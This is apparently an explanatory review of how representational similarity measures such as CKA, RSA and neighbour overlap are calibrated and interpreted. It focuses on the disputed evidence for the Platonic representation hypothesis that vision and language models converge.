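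Constructed networks show what is possible, but ordinary training may rarely produce such extremes. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) examines 20 pairs of networks that had different training histories and then received the same further training. In 16 pairs, the two networks reached matching accuracy, yet their representations still depended on their histories. The average score for this dependence was 0.139, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.127 to 0.153. The matched networks also gave different predictions for about 3 per cent of inputs, so their functions were not quite the same.

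A low similarity score for two networks that behave alike is therefore not necessarily an error, because their internals may differ. A high score for two networks that behave differently may also be correct, since they may share a hidden layer but read it out in different ways. The outside evidence used to judge a measure has to match the claim. One can train new classifiers on two layers to test whether they contain the same information. If the claim is that two networks give the same answers, one can compare the answers directly, without a representational measure.

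Another risk of choosing a method by how well it predicts behaviour is that it may be worse at identifying the right model. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgements about which of three pictures is the odd one out. Fits that allowed any linear transformation of a model's representation predicted these judgements best. They then used each fitted model to simulate human answers, and refitted all 20 models to the simulated data. The model that had generated the data ranked first less than 80 per cent of the time, even with 4.2 million training judgements, and less than half the time with 100,000. Less flexible fits identified the right model more often but predicted human judgements less well. These figures come from one behavioural task, so the trade-off may be milder or more severe with brain data.

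### Should researchers report several measures?

Another position is that similarity has no single meaning, so no single score can capture it. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* describes similarity as inherently multidimensional and finds that combining measures separates groups of models better. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* rejects a universal measure and argues that researchers should decide which maps between networks count as irrelevant for their application. Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures, each tied to the kind of similarity it quantifies.

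Using several measures helps when one has a blind spot, as mean CCA does when a class moves, but not when all of them are insensitive to the same difference. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) trained networks to recognise digits and pushed hidden units in some of them to specialise in single digits. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5 per cent, and RSA, CKA and Procrustes scores against the ordinary networks were all above 0.93. Yet the internal pathways for different digits were more separate in the specialised networks, so three high scores were no better evidence than one that the networks worked in the same way.

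Reporting several measures also gives researchers more scores to choose from. They can limit this by stating beforehand which score bears on which claim.

### Should researchers first attend to what they compare?

Khaous and Wisniewski put the choice of what to compare before the choice of measure, because a measure's invariances apply only once the matrix of activations exists and cannot correct earlier decisions. Those decisions can affect some models more than others. In their speech study, merging 28 English vowel categories into 12 raised the scores of the six weakest representations by 0.123 on average, and those of the six strongest by only 0.028. The merging also reduced a strong pre-trained model's advantage over its untrained counterparts from 0.317 to 0.224.

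Choosing layers had a similar effect. When Khaous and Wisniewski reported each model at its best layer, the search over layers accounted for 46 per cent of the reported margin. When they instead matched models by relative depth, none of 32 paired comparisons survived.

Their study also has a reference that does not depend on any of the models, which the third check requires and most comparisons lack. The reference was highly reproducible, with a median correlation of 0.997 between halves of the data after a standard correction. It could still mislead, because a consistent error in the acoustic measurements would appear in both halves and go unnoticed.

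Their own rankings showed that this priority holds for the order of the models only when there are few categories. The sizes of all these effects are also specific to vowels. Still, neither shuffling the inputs nor applying a second measure to the same categories can reveal that the categories are unrepresentative. Researchers therefore need to settle the inputs, their grouping and the layers before they use a disagreement to judge the measures.

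## Does the evidence that larger models converge depend on the measure?

The best-known claim based on similarity scores is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that neural networks are converging towards a shared statistical model of reality, even when they are trained on different data, for different objectives and on different kinds of input. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are like shadows cast by one world, and better models recover more of that world.

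The evidence depends on the measure. Neighbour overlap between vision and language models rises as the language model becomes more capable. CKA and Procrustes scores rise too, but much of that trend disappears after calibration against shuffled inputs, and researchers disagree about what this means.

### An ideal world in which all distances agree

Huh and colleagues expect convergence for several reasons. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a single task, larger models can get closer to the best representation, and deep networks favour simple solutions, a tendency that strengthens as they grow. These pressures don't determine what the shared representation would look like, so the researchers also analyse an idealised world made up of discrete events.

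In this world, every event has exactly one image $x$ and one text $y$, and no two events share an image or a text. A contrastive learner sees pairs of images and learns to tell pairs that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. If it learns this perfectly, the inner product of two images' activations is

$$\langle f(x_a),f(x_b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)}+c_X .$$

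Here $P(x_a,x_b)$ is the probability that the two images occur close together, $P(x_a)$ and $P(x_b)$ are their overall frequencies, and $c_X$ is a constant. The logarithm, called pointwise mutual information, is positive when the images occur together more often than they would by chance.

A language model trained in the same way on the texts has the same probabilities, because each text represents the same event as its image. Its inner products can therefore differ from the vision model's only by a constant. The constant cancels in the squared distance $K_{aa}+K_{bb}-2K_{ab}$, so the distance between every pair of inputs is the same in both networks. Linear CKA and neighbour overlap would both be 1, and the Procrustes distance would be 0.

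Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real captions leave out much of what an image contains, and they expect the information two inputs share to limit how similar their representations can become. In a preliminary test, they used a language model to shorten detailed image captions to various lengths. The more detail a caption kept, the more closely its representation matched the vision models' representations of the image.

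The argument also depends on a suitable training objective. In the simplified model of contrastive learning described earlier, even ideal learners with different loss functions produce distances in the same order but of different sizes.

### What the original experiments measured

In their first experiment, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, using neighbour overlap with $k=10$. They trained linear classifiers on each model's activations for 19 tasks and counted a task as solved if the accuracy reached 80 per cent of the best model's. They grouped the models by the number of tasks solved. Overlap was higher among models that solved many tasks than among models that solved few.

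These groups differ in more than competence. Of the 78 models, 49 are small convolutional networks trained with one loss function on 49 different image datasets, some of them synthetic. Weak models may differ from one another partly because they were trained on different images.

The second experiment compares vision transformers with language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families on 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. Huh and colleagues again used $k=10$ and took the highest score over all pairs of layers. Language models that predicted text better had higher overlap with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Overlap was highest for CLIP, a family of vision models trained on images with their captions, and fell when CLIP models received further training on image classification alone.

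The scores reach only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. This is about 16 times the chance baseline of 0.0098, which is good evidence of some shared structure. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences.

This evidence also covers only part of the hypothesis. In the ideal world, networks agree on all distances, but neighbour overlap measures only which inputs are close. Shi and colleagues make this point by placing the hypothesis at the top of their ordering of measures and its main evidence near the bottom.

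Huh and colleagues chose neighbour overlap after early attempts with CKA showed only a "very weak trend", even among models of the same kind. They argue that CKA is too strict for their purpose, because the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. They also used CKNNA, a variant of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both networks. The upward trend became clearer as they reduced the number of neighbours from all inputs to a few.

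This is a reasonable argument for studying neighbours, but it narrows the claim. Neighbour overlap doesn't measure how similar an orange is to Bill Gates, so a trend in it cannot show that models converge on that similarity.

### The trend after calibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison between vision and language models in a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They used the same 1,024 image–caption pairs, 12 language models and 17 vision models, giving 204 model pairs. For each one, they took the highest score over all layer pairs, as the original study did, and then calibrated it with the shuffling procedure described earlier.

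The table gives the correlation between the similarity scores and the language models' capability ranking. A value near 1 means that more capable language models consistently have higher scores.

| Measure | Raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| RV coefficient | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
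| Neighbour overlap, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKNNA, $k=10$ | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The results for Procrustes and the RV coefficient cover only 48 pairs, because calibrating some of the measures takes a lot of computation. Gröger and colleagues plot the SVCCA scores without giving a correlation, and the upward trend in those scores also disappears after calibration. The results were similar when they changed the significance level or replaced the capability ranking with a continuous measure of how well each model predicts text.

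They also compared the language models with four sizes of VideoMAE, a video model, on 1,024 videos. Calibrated CKA again showed no trend with the language models' capability. Neighbour overlap rose with capability for the two larger video models, but not clearly for the two smaller ones, which may be too weak to show the trend.

The high raw correlation for CKA, 0.86, is compatible with the very weak trend that Huh and colleagues saw. A correlation measures how consistently scores rise, not how much, so a small but steady increase can produce a high value.

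The correlation of 0.45 after calibration is compatible with no trend and with a strong one. The 204 pairs involve only 12 language models, and a correlation of 0.45 across 12 independent models would have a 95 per cent interval from about −0.17 to 0.81. The result also depends on the vision models. The RV coefficient and linear CKA have the same formula, so the gap between 0.31 and 0.45 comes entirely from the choice of model pairs.

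For all 204 pairs of models, CKA and neighbour overlap were significantly above their shuffled values, so the models are more alike than chance under both kinds of measure. Calibration weakened the evidence that global similarity grows with capability, but it did not remove the evidence that the similarity exists.

Calibration can hardly change the neighbour-overlap trend, because the chance baseline is the same for every pair of models and, with 1,024 inputs, the search over layers adds only a few thousandths. The trend's survival after calibration confirms that chance similarity did not create it, but gives no further reason to think that the trend reflects a shared model of reality.

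### The Aristotelian hypothesis

Based on these results, Gröger and colleagues propose a narrower hypothesis, that networks converge to shared local neighbourhood relationships. They call it Aristotelian, after Plato's student, whose *Categories* discusses relations between things. They present it as refining the Platonic hypothesis rather than refuting it, because networks that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours.

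*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* points out that CKA and neighbour overlap differ in what they compare as well as in scale. They could give different results because models agree on nearby inputs but not distant ones, or because models agree on the order of distances but not their sizes. The contrast between the two measures is therefore not enough on its own to call the convergence "local".

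Gröger and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities with a version of CKA that also looks only at close neighbours but takes their distances into account. It uses a Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x_i,x_j)=e^{-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2},$$

which gives a pair of inputs little weight once their distance is well above the bandwidth $\sigma$. At $\sigma=0.1$, most pairs of models were no more similar than chance. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how close those neighbours are.

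That conclusion is too strong, because the test at this bandwidth had little chance of detecting agreement. The activation vectors have length one, so squared distances run from 0 to 4. With $\sigma=0.1$, two inputs at a squared distance of 0.1 already have a kernel value of 0.007. As in the earlier test with two cubes, raw CKA is close to 1 for any two networks, whether or not the inputs match. At $\sigma=0.5$, similarity was above chance and at first rose with capability, then levelled off and fell slightly for the largest models. At $\sigma=2$ and $\sigma=5$, similarity was also above chance but did not keep rising with capability.

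CKNNA also leaves open whether models increasingly agree on local distances. It uses inner products between neighbours, and its trend survives calibration, but its score also rises when two networks share more neighbours.

Gröger and colleagues suggest that different objectives and architectures change the scale of distances but preserve the order of neighbours. The curve-fitting test by Shi and colleagues, described earlier, counts against this idea as a claim about all distances, because it showed that vision and language models also differ in which inputs they place far apart. The idea could still hold for close neighbours.

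### How calibration can reverse a trend

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues argued that the CKA trend could have disappeared because the calibration was applied to a maximum over layers. The threshold follows the largest chance baseline among all layer pairs, so a baseline that grows quickly with model size can lower the calibrated score even when the raw score rises.

Their Corollary 1 states when this happens. Let $s_1<s_2$ be the highest raw scores of a smaller and a larger language model with the same vision model, and let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be the largest baselines in each comparison. If the threshold equals the largest baseline, the calibrated score is

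$$\frac{s-b}{1-b}=1-\frac{1-s}{1-b}.$$

As long as the smaller model's score is above its baseline, calibration reverses the order whenever

$$\frac{1-s_1}{1-b_1}<\frac{1-s_2}{1-b_2}.$$

The baseline must therefore rise by more than the score. The formal version also allows the threshold to differ from the largest baseline by a known margin. If both comparisons have the same largest baseline, calibration cannot reverse the order of two scores that differ by more than the combined margins. This applies to neighbour overlap and debiased CKA.

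A numerical example shows why the choice of layer matters:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Highest raw CKA | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Largest baseline among all layer pairs | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Calibrated maximum | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Baseline of the best layer pair itself | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Best layer pair, calibrated alone | 0.37 | 0.42 |

The larger model scores lower after calibration because a layer pair other than its best one has a high baseline. Its best pair still shows more similarity to the vision model than the smaller model's best pair does, although choosing that pair for its high score also introduces a slight bias.

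Some reversals may be correct even though the corollary holds. It also applies to a single layer pair fixed in advance, where a rising baseline may mean that the raw trend was inflated. In the earlier example with 1,024 inputs, correcting for the baseline reversed the order of two pairs and recovered the order they would have had with unlimited data. Deciding whether a reversal is a correction or an overcorrection requires evidence from the layers themselves.

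### Four families of language models

Shi and colleagues tested the idea on the same image–caption pairs and the same 17 vision models. To measure the size trend within each family of language models, they computed the rank correlation between model size and CKA, averaged over the vision models. Each CKA score is the maximum over layers.

| Language models | Parameters | Raw trend | Calibrated trend |
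|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In the first three families, the largest baseline grew at least as fast as the raw score. In Pythia, the raw score rose by 0.024 with each doubling of model size and the threshold by 0.0063, so the trend remained. This matches the corollary. Shi and colleagues had also predicted from each model's own activations that calibration would lower the LLaMA-1 trend by at least 0.10, and it did. The same prediction for Pythia failed in a test whose rules they had fixed in advance.

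The thresholds were easier to forecast. For OpenLLaMA, Shi and colleagues used forecast thresholds and raw scores to predict the order of calibrated scores. They made predictions for 30 of the 34 comparisons that involved the largest model, and all 30 were correct. These results support the mechanism well, even though it did not remove the trend in every family.

The reversal in LLaMA-1 is based on only three model sizes. Three scores can fall in six orders, so a perfect upward trend would appear by chance one time in six. Averaging over 17 vision models adds little independent evidence, because each average uses the same three language models. Depth and width also both increase with model size in these families, so the comparison can't separate their effects on the trend.

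The two analyses also differ in how they group and rank models. Gröger and colleagues pooled three families and ranked the models by capability, so their correlation can partly reflect differences between families. Shi and colleagues ranked models by size within each family.

### The same trends at fixed layers

To avoid the search over layers, Shi and colleagues also compared models at two fixed depths, halfway through each network and at the last layer. With the preprocessing that Huh and colleagues used, calibration left the sign of the CKA trend unchanged at both depths in all four families. For BLOOMZ at the halfway point, the trend was 0.70 after they subtracted the average shuffled score. Shi and colleagues conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

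The preprocessing matters a great deal here. Transformers often have a few units with extremely large activations, so Huh and colleagues cut off the largest values before scaling each activation vector to length one. When Shi and colleagues skipped the cut-off, the BLOOMZ trend at mid depth changed as follows:

| Measure | With cut-off | Without cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.70 | −1.00 |
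| Neighbour overlap | 0.84 | −0.92 |

Neither choice is obviously right. The cut-off alters the network's real activations, but without it a few units may dominate the distances. Both measures rise with size under one choice and fall under the other, so for these models the conclusion depends more on the preprocessing than on the measure. This also makes the neighbour-overlap trend less secure than its survival after calibration might suggest.

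The borrowed threshold cannot explain the whole reversal in LLaMA-1. Shi and colleagues also calibrated each layer pair separately and then took the maximum, expecting the trend to keep its sign, but it reversed again, to −0.88. In this procedure, a high baseline in one layer pair does not lower another pair's score. The raw trend at the best-matching layers may have been largely a rise in their own baselines.

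### Has anyone shown that global convergence does not happen?

A calibrated trend near zero could mean that global similarity stays flat as models improve, that the method fails to detect a rise, or that 12 language models are too few to show one. Only the first would be evidence against global convergence. In their conclusion, Gröger and colleagues say only that there is little evidence for global convergence, and they note that similarity scores have no true scale to check them against.

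The two studies conflict on debiased CKA, which should help settle the question because its chance baseline is zero at every layer. Gröger and colleagues report that calibration lowers the measure's trend from 0.65 to −0.01. In the four families that Shi and colleagues tested, calibration changed the trend by at most 0.06.

A rough calculation makes the smaller change more plausible. With 1,024 inputs, debiased CKA scores computed after shuffling have a standard deviation of 0.0014. If they are roughly normal, the threshold for the highest score among a thousand layer pairs should be about 0.005. Subtracting 0.005 could erase a correlation of 0.65 only if the models' scores differed by similarly small amounts. Differences in the models and in how the trend was computed may explain part of the conflict, but not why calibration had such a large effect in one study.

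If the smaller change is right, the raw correlation of 0.65 in Gröger and colleagues' own table is evidence for some global convergence. Neither chance baselines nor the search over layers could have contributed much to it. It is weaker than the trend in neighbour overlap, and it depends on the same preprocessing and the same 12 language models.

Gröger and colleagues do not seem to have answered the October paper yet. Their central warning still holds, because wide layers and few inputs inflate ordinary CKA and Procrustes scores, so a rise in those raw scores cannot establish convergence. Shi and colleagues have shown that losing the trend in a calibrated maximum does not rule out convergence. Their fixed-layer results leave global convergence possible but do not demonstrate it, because a trend can keep its sign while changing greatly in size, and some families contain only three models.

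The positive evidence for shared neighbours is better, but it also comes from a limited set of models. The largest language model Shi and colleagues tested has 30 billion parameters and dates from 2023. Applying any of these trends to the much more capable models of late 2026 is extrapolation.

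## Do models share only near neighbours, or a wider arrangement too?

The best evidence that larger models converge comes from comparing ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 inputs, or about one per cent of a small set. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, searched for neighbours among millions of inputs and concluded that vision and language models share only coarse structure. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* is more favourable to convergence, concluding that models increasingly agree on links that span the whole set. Shi and colleagues argue that the two studies conflict largely because their scores measure different things.

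### From a thousand inputs to fifteen million

Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images as queries and enlarged the pool searched for each query's neighbours, first to a million captioned images and then to 15 million. Their main comparison is between DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, and the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA.

| Neighbours counted | Overlap, 1,024 inputs | Overlap, 15 million inputs |
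|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |

When $k$ grew with the pool, always equalling one per cent of the inputs, the overlap stayed about the same.

At fixed $k$, overlap does not fall for every pair of models as the pool grows. Two OpenLLaMA models of different sizes agreed on the single nearest neighbour for 59 to 62 per cent of queries at every pool size, and two sizes of DINOv2 agreed for 35 to 45 per cent. Agreement is easier for these pairs because each shares a training recipe. DINOv2 and CLIP do not share one, but their overlap was also far more stable than the overlap between vision and language models.

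Koepke and colleagues ruled out several other causes. The overlap still fell when they reselected the best layers at each pool size and when they used other vision and language models. It also fell when they replaced the Wikipedia captions with detailed descriptions of about 500 words, although these raised the scores. Video and audio models showed the same fall when compared with a language model.

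An overlap of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the overlap expected by chance with 15 million inputs. Koepke and colleagues do not count this as convergence, because identical representations would have the same neighbours no matter how dense the pool was. Many of the single-neighbour matches that remained in the largest pools were also near-duplicate images that their filter had missed.

Whether more capable language models match DINOv2 better also depends on $k$. With a million inputs, this trend disappeared at $k=10$ but returned when $k$ was one per cent of the pool. Its absence at $k=10$ is weak evidence against convergence at short range. At an overlap of around 0.01, the 1,024 queries yield only about 100 shared neighbours in total, so a modest trend would be hard to see.

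### What a fixed number of neighbours tests

Suppose that two models sort inputs into the same 20 equal categories but arrange the members of each category independently. With 1,000 inputs, each input has 49 others in its category, and the models share on average 10/49 of its ten nearest neighbours, an overlap of 0.20. With a million inputs, each has 49,999 others, and the overlap falls to 0.0002. Raising $k$, the number of neighbours compared, from ten to 10,000 brings the overlap back to 0.20. The models share only the categories in all three cases, but with $k$ fixed, the overlap depends on ever closer neighbours as the set grows.

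This is the core of Shi and colleagues' reply, and they prove a more general version of it. Take one input and its $k$ nearest neighbours in network A. In network B, choose a distance threshold, and let $X$ be the number of those neighbours that lie beyond it and $Y$ the number of other inputs that lie within it. The number of neighbours that B replaces is always between $X$ and $Y$. If B's distances are independent and continuous given A's, some threshold gives $X$ and $Y$ the same expected value $\kappa$, and then

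$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\text{neighbours replaced}]-\kappa\,\big|\le\sqrt{\kappa/2}.$$

With $k=100$ and $\kappa=80$, for example, the expected overlap must lie between 0.14 and 0.26. If inputs are added while $k$ stays fixed, the $k$ nearest neighbours lie within a smaller distance, where the two networks may agree much less.

How fast the overlap falls depends on the pair of models. In the test described earlier, Shi and colleagues enlarged a set of captioned photographs. Each doubling of the set would cut chance overlap by 50 per cent. It cut the measured overlap by about 33 per cent for a typical vision–language pair, about 14 per cent for two vision models and less than 1 per cent for language models that differed only in random seed.

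In the example with 20 categories, the overlap also halves each time the number of inputs doubles. Real vision–language pairs lose less than half their overlap with each doubling, which suggests that they share some structure finer than a single level of categories, at least up to 16,384 inputs. Shi and colleagues conjecture that the overlap eventually goes to zero if one model separates inputs that the other places arbitrarily close together, but they have not proved it, and their measurements stop well short of 15 million inputs.

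They also repeated the comparison with three sentence encoders in place of the language models. As they had predicted, the overlap again stayed nearly constant when $k$ and the set grew in proportion, for both $k=10$ and $k=100$. With the original models, the scores at $k=1$ differed by up to 19 per cent from those at $k=10$ for the same ratio of $k$ to set size.

The two studies disagree less than their framing suggests. Koepke and colleagues point out that a fixed $k$ probes finer structure in a larger pool, and Shi and colleagues say only that the change of scale causes at least part of the collapse. The collapse still shows that vision and language models disagree about close neighbours, because a change of scale could not lower the score of two models that agreed at every distance. But the original study never tested such close neighbours, so the collapse does not show that the models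 agree less than that study found. Koepke and colleagues also apply the point about scale to the Aristotelian hypothesis, noting that the "local" neighbourhoods that kept their trend after calibration cover about one per cent of the data, which would be 10,000 inputs in a set of a million.

Neighbour overlap is also sensitive to differences in sampling density, while CKA and RSA are not. Koepke and colleagues used a dataset with up to 12 generated images for each caption. As they added images, overlap at $k=10$ fell from 0.119 to 0.012, while CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 and RSA between 0.56 and 0.59. With more images per caption, an image's nearest neighbours are mostly other images of the same caption, while the caption's nearest neighbours are different captions. The tenfold fall reflects this mismatch in density and gives almost no evidence about whether the two models arrange the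 captions and images alike.

### How much of the wider arrangement do vision and language models share?

Koepke and colleagues then compared the models across all distances, using ImageNet photographs and long captions written by a language model. Their benchmark was the agreement between two vision models given the same photographs. They calibrated all scores against shuffled pairings.

| What the score compares | Vision–language score as a share of the vision–vision score |
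|---|---|
| CKA, all images | 83–92% |
| RSA, all images | 51–58% |
| RSA, averages of each category | about 84% |
| RSA, images within one category | 77–85% |

The models do share a wider arrangement, but CKA and RSA give different estimates of how much, because the smaller principal components affect RSA more. With only the top three components of each model, RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA was 0.75. With all components, RSA was 0.55, while CKA was only 0.01 lower than with three. Those three components hold about 30 per cent of the variance in each model but 80 per cent of the weight in CKA. RSA ranks every distance, and the smaller components often determine which of two similar distances is larger.

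Those smaller components contain more than noise. Distances computed from a model's top three components correlate at only about 0.7 with distances from its full representation, and the correlation rises steadily as more components are included. Two vision models, or two language models, also agree on the full ordering almost as well as on the truncated one. The finer structure is therefore consistent among vision models and among language models, but differs between the two groups.

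The shares in the table show that agreement within categories comes about as close to its benchmark as agreement between categories, which does not support Koepke and colleagues' description of the gap as largest in the finest structure. The ordering of all distances falls furthest short. However, the added components lower RSA much less when each category is reduced to its average, which does suggest disagreement among individual images. The contrast between "coarse" and "fine" fits the neighbour results better than it fits these results.

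Missing detail in the captions accounts for part of the gap. Richer captions increased agreement with the vision models, but the gains levelled off at 100 to 250 words. Caption length also affects the earlier calibration results, because Gröger and colleagues used the short original captions. On the 1,024 Wikipedia images, longer captions raised RSA between vision and language from 0.48 to 0.64 and CKA from 0.66 to 0.82.

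### Do newer language models continue the trend?

The earlier trend studies stopped at language models from 2023 and 2024. Koepke and colleagues used the 19 language models in the original study to fit a line that predicts neighbour overlap with DINOv2 from benchmark scores. They then tested the line on 36 other models, most of them newer. An $R^2$ of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative value would mean the line does worse than guessing the average overlap of those 36 models every time.

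| Benchmark | Neighbour overlap | Calibrated RSA | Calibrated CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting Wikipedia text | 0.49 | −0.07 | −0.31 |
| Everyday inference | 0.30 | −0.26 | −0.42 |
| Science questions | −0.58 | −0.63 | −0.75 |
| General knowledge | −0.66 | −0.62 | −0.49 |
| Logic | −1.41 | −1.11 | −1.28 |
| Arithmetic | −1.75 | −1.43 | −1.22 |

Even the two positive values are fragile, because the line failed for both groups on all six benchmarks when Koepke and colleagues separated models with only basic pre-training from those with further training. The line could also fail if similarity were still rising but more slowly. However, flexible curves fitted to the RSA and CKA scores flattened over the range of the newer models. The vision model may be limiting similarity, although all four sizes of DINOv2 gave the same result. No one has yet scaled up the vision and language models together.

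Among the original 19 models, with calibrated RSA, capability explained 60 per cent of the variation in similarity on the everyday-inference benchmark and 69 per cent on the text-prediction benchmark. With calibrated CKA, it explained only 21 and 32 per cent. At least one measure that uses all distances therefore still showed a substantial trend after calibration, which counts against the view that only neighbourhoods were converging. The newer models do not continue that trend either.

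### Separating scale from exact distance

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* uses a two-by-two design that varies whether links join near neighbours or connect the whole set, and whether the comparison checks only which inputs are linked or measures how long the links are.

| | Which inputs are linked | How long the shared links are |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Neighbour overlap | The same, weighted by agreement in length |
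| Global | Spanning-tree overlap | The same, weighted by agreement in length |

A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all inputs. To build it, go through all pairs of inputs from the closest to the farthest and link a pair whenever the two inputs are not yet connected, directly or through others. For $n$ inputs the tree has $n-1$ links and no loops. If $T_X$ and $T_Y$ are the trees of two networks, their overlap is

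$$\frac{|T_X\cap T_Y|}{n-1}.$$

The weighted versions multiply each shared link between inputs $i$ and $j$ by

$$w_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{|\log d^X_{ij}-\log d^Y_{ij}|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $d^X_{ij}$ and $d^Y_{ij}$ are the link's lengths in the two networks, each divided by a typical large distance in that network. A smaller $\tau$ demands closer agreement. If the lengths differ by 10 per cent, the link counts for 0.91 at $\tau=1$, for 0.39 at $\tau=0.1$ and for almost nothing at $\tau=0.01$.

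The study applied these scores to the 204 pairs of vision and language models from the calibration dispute, again taking the best layers and calibrating the maximum. Spanning-tree overlap was above chance for every pair and generally rose with model size. It also ranked the pairs almost exactly as neighbour overlap did, with a rank correlation of 0.968. When the study demanded agreement in length, both scores fell at nearly the same rate:

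| $\tau$ | Neighbour score retained | Spanning-tree score retained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores had to fall somewhat, because the weights can only lower them. The figures at $\tau=1$ correspond to shared links whose lengths differ by very roughly 17 to 20 per cent. The trend with model size also weakened as $\tau$ shrank, at both scales and for both vision and language models. This is more telling than the fall itself, because the study measured the trend with rank correlations, which a uniform fall in the scores would not change. The same pattern appeared with a different distance measure and in 143 pairs of video and language models.

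At the strictest setting, $\tau=0.0001$, the weighted neighbour score was above chance for 89.7 per cent of the pairs, but the tree score was above chance for only 40.2 per cent. The study presents this as a difference between local and global structure, but sample size may be enough to explain it. With $k=10$ and 1,024 inputs, the neighbour score uses 10,240 links and the tree score uses 1,023. At this setting, a link counts only if its lengths in the two models match to within about 0.01 per cent, so two models that share 100 tree links may well have none that count.

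### How much of a spanning tree is nearest neighbours?

Shi and colleagues show that the two scores largely count the same links, so the correlation of 0.968 is weaker support for convergence beyond neighbourhoods than it appears. If no two distances are equal, every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. When the building procedure reaches that link, it has processed no other link to that input, so the input is still unconnected and the procedure must keep the link.

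The number of nearest-neighbour links is $n$ minus the number of pairs that are each other's nearest neighbour, because each of those pairs yields one link instead of two. Nearest-neighbour links therefore make up at least half of the links in any tree. In the vision and language models that Shi and colleagues tested, they made up about 84 to 85 per cent. The remaining links are bridges, which join the clusters formed by the nearest-neighbour links.

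In 136 pairs of vision and language models compared on 2,047 inputs, a median of 88 per cent of the links shared by the two models' spanning trees were nearest-neighbour links at mid depth, and 89 per cent at the last layer. Spanning-tree overlap was only 1.2 to 1.3 times the overlap of single nearest neighbours. A size trend in the tree score can therefore come almost entirely from nearest neighbours.

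Bridges make up only 11 to 12 per cent of the shared links, but this does not show that the models disagree about them, because bridges are only about 15 per cent of each tree. The models share bridges at roughly three-quarters of the rate for nearest-neighbour links. Shi and colleagues found more shared bridges than chance would produce in 93 per cent of pairs at mid depth and in all pairs at the last layer. They could not establish that larger models share more bridges. In the BLOOMZ family at the last layer, the correlation with size was 0.57, with a p-value of 0.23 after correction for multiple tests.

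Even a perfect match between trees would not determine much of the global arrangement. For example, bending a straight row of points into a horseshoe does not change its tree, as long as the two ends stay farther apart than adjacent points are. But the ends are the most distant pair in the row and may be fairly close in the horseshoe. RSA would detect this difference, so it is the better test of long-range arrangement.

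### Same order, different distances

Two models can also agree on every neighbour and every tree link while differing in all their distances. Shi and colleagues' Theorem 3 shows that training can produce this outcome in the simplified contrastive learners described earlier, where one model's distances are a curved function of the other's.

The theorem assumes a finite set of inputs with a true similarity $K(x,x')$ between every two of them, equal to 1 for an input with itself. Pairs of related inputs occur with probability

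$$P_+(x,x')=P(x)\,P(x')\,\frac{e^{K(x,x')/t}}{Z},$$

where $P(x)$ is the overall frequency of $x$, the temperature $t$ sets how strongly similarity affects which inputs occur together, and $Z$ is the same for every input. One learner uses InfoNCE, a loss that rewards picking an input's true partner from a list that also contains random inputs. With unlimited data it recovers pointwise mutual information up to a constant, as in the ideal world of Huh and colleagues, and hence $K$ itself. The other uses the spectral contrastive loss, which leads it to the ratio $P_+(x,x')/(P(x)P(x'))$ without the logarithm. Scaled so that every activation vector has length one, its inner products are $e^{(K-1)/t}$. Its squared distances therefore follow the bending formula given earlier, with $\beta=1/t$, and keep the same order.

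As the training data grow, the two learners reliably agree on neighbour sets, spanning trees and RSA with Spearman's correlation, while their CKA settles below 1. Two learners with the same loss also agree on the distances. Training InfoNCE at a lower temperature only multiplies all squared distances by a constant, which does not change CKA.

The theorem could explain high neighbour overlap with low CKA, or shared links whose lengths differ systematically. The length-weighted scores in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* cannot identify a systematic bend as the cause, because random error lowers them too. But the theorem cannot explain differences in the order of distances. It predicts perfect neighbour overlap, whereas real vision and language models share fewer than two of ten neighbours even in a set of 1,024, and their RSA is far below that between two vision models.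 The curve-fitting test described earlier also found almost no sign of a bend in these models.

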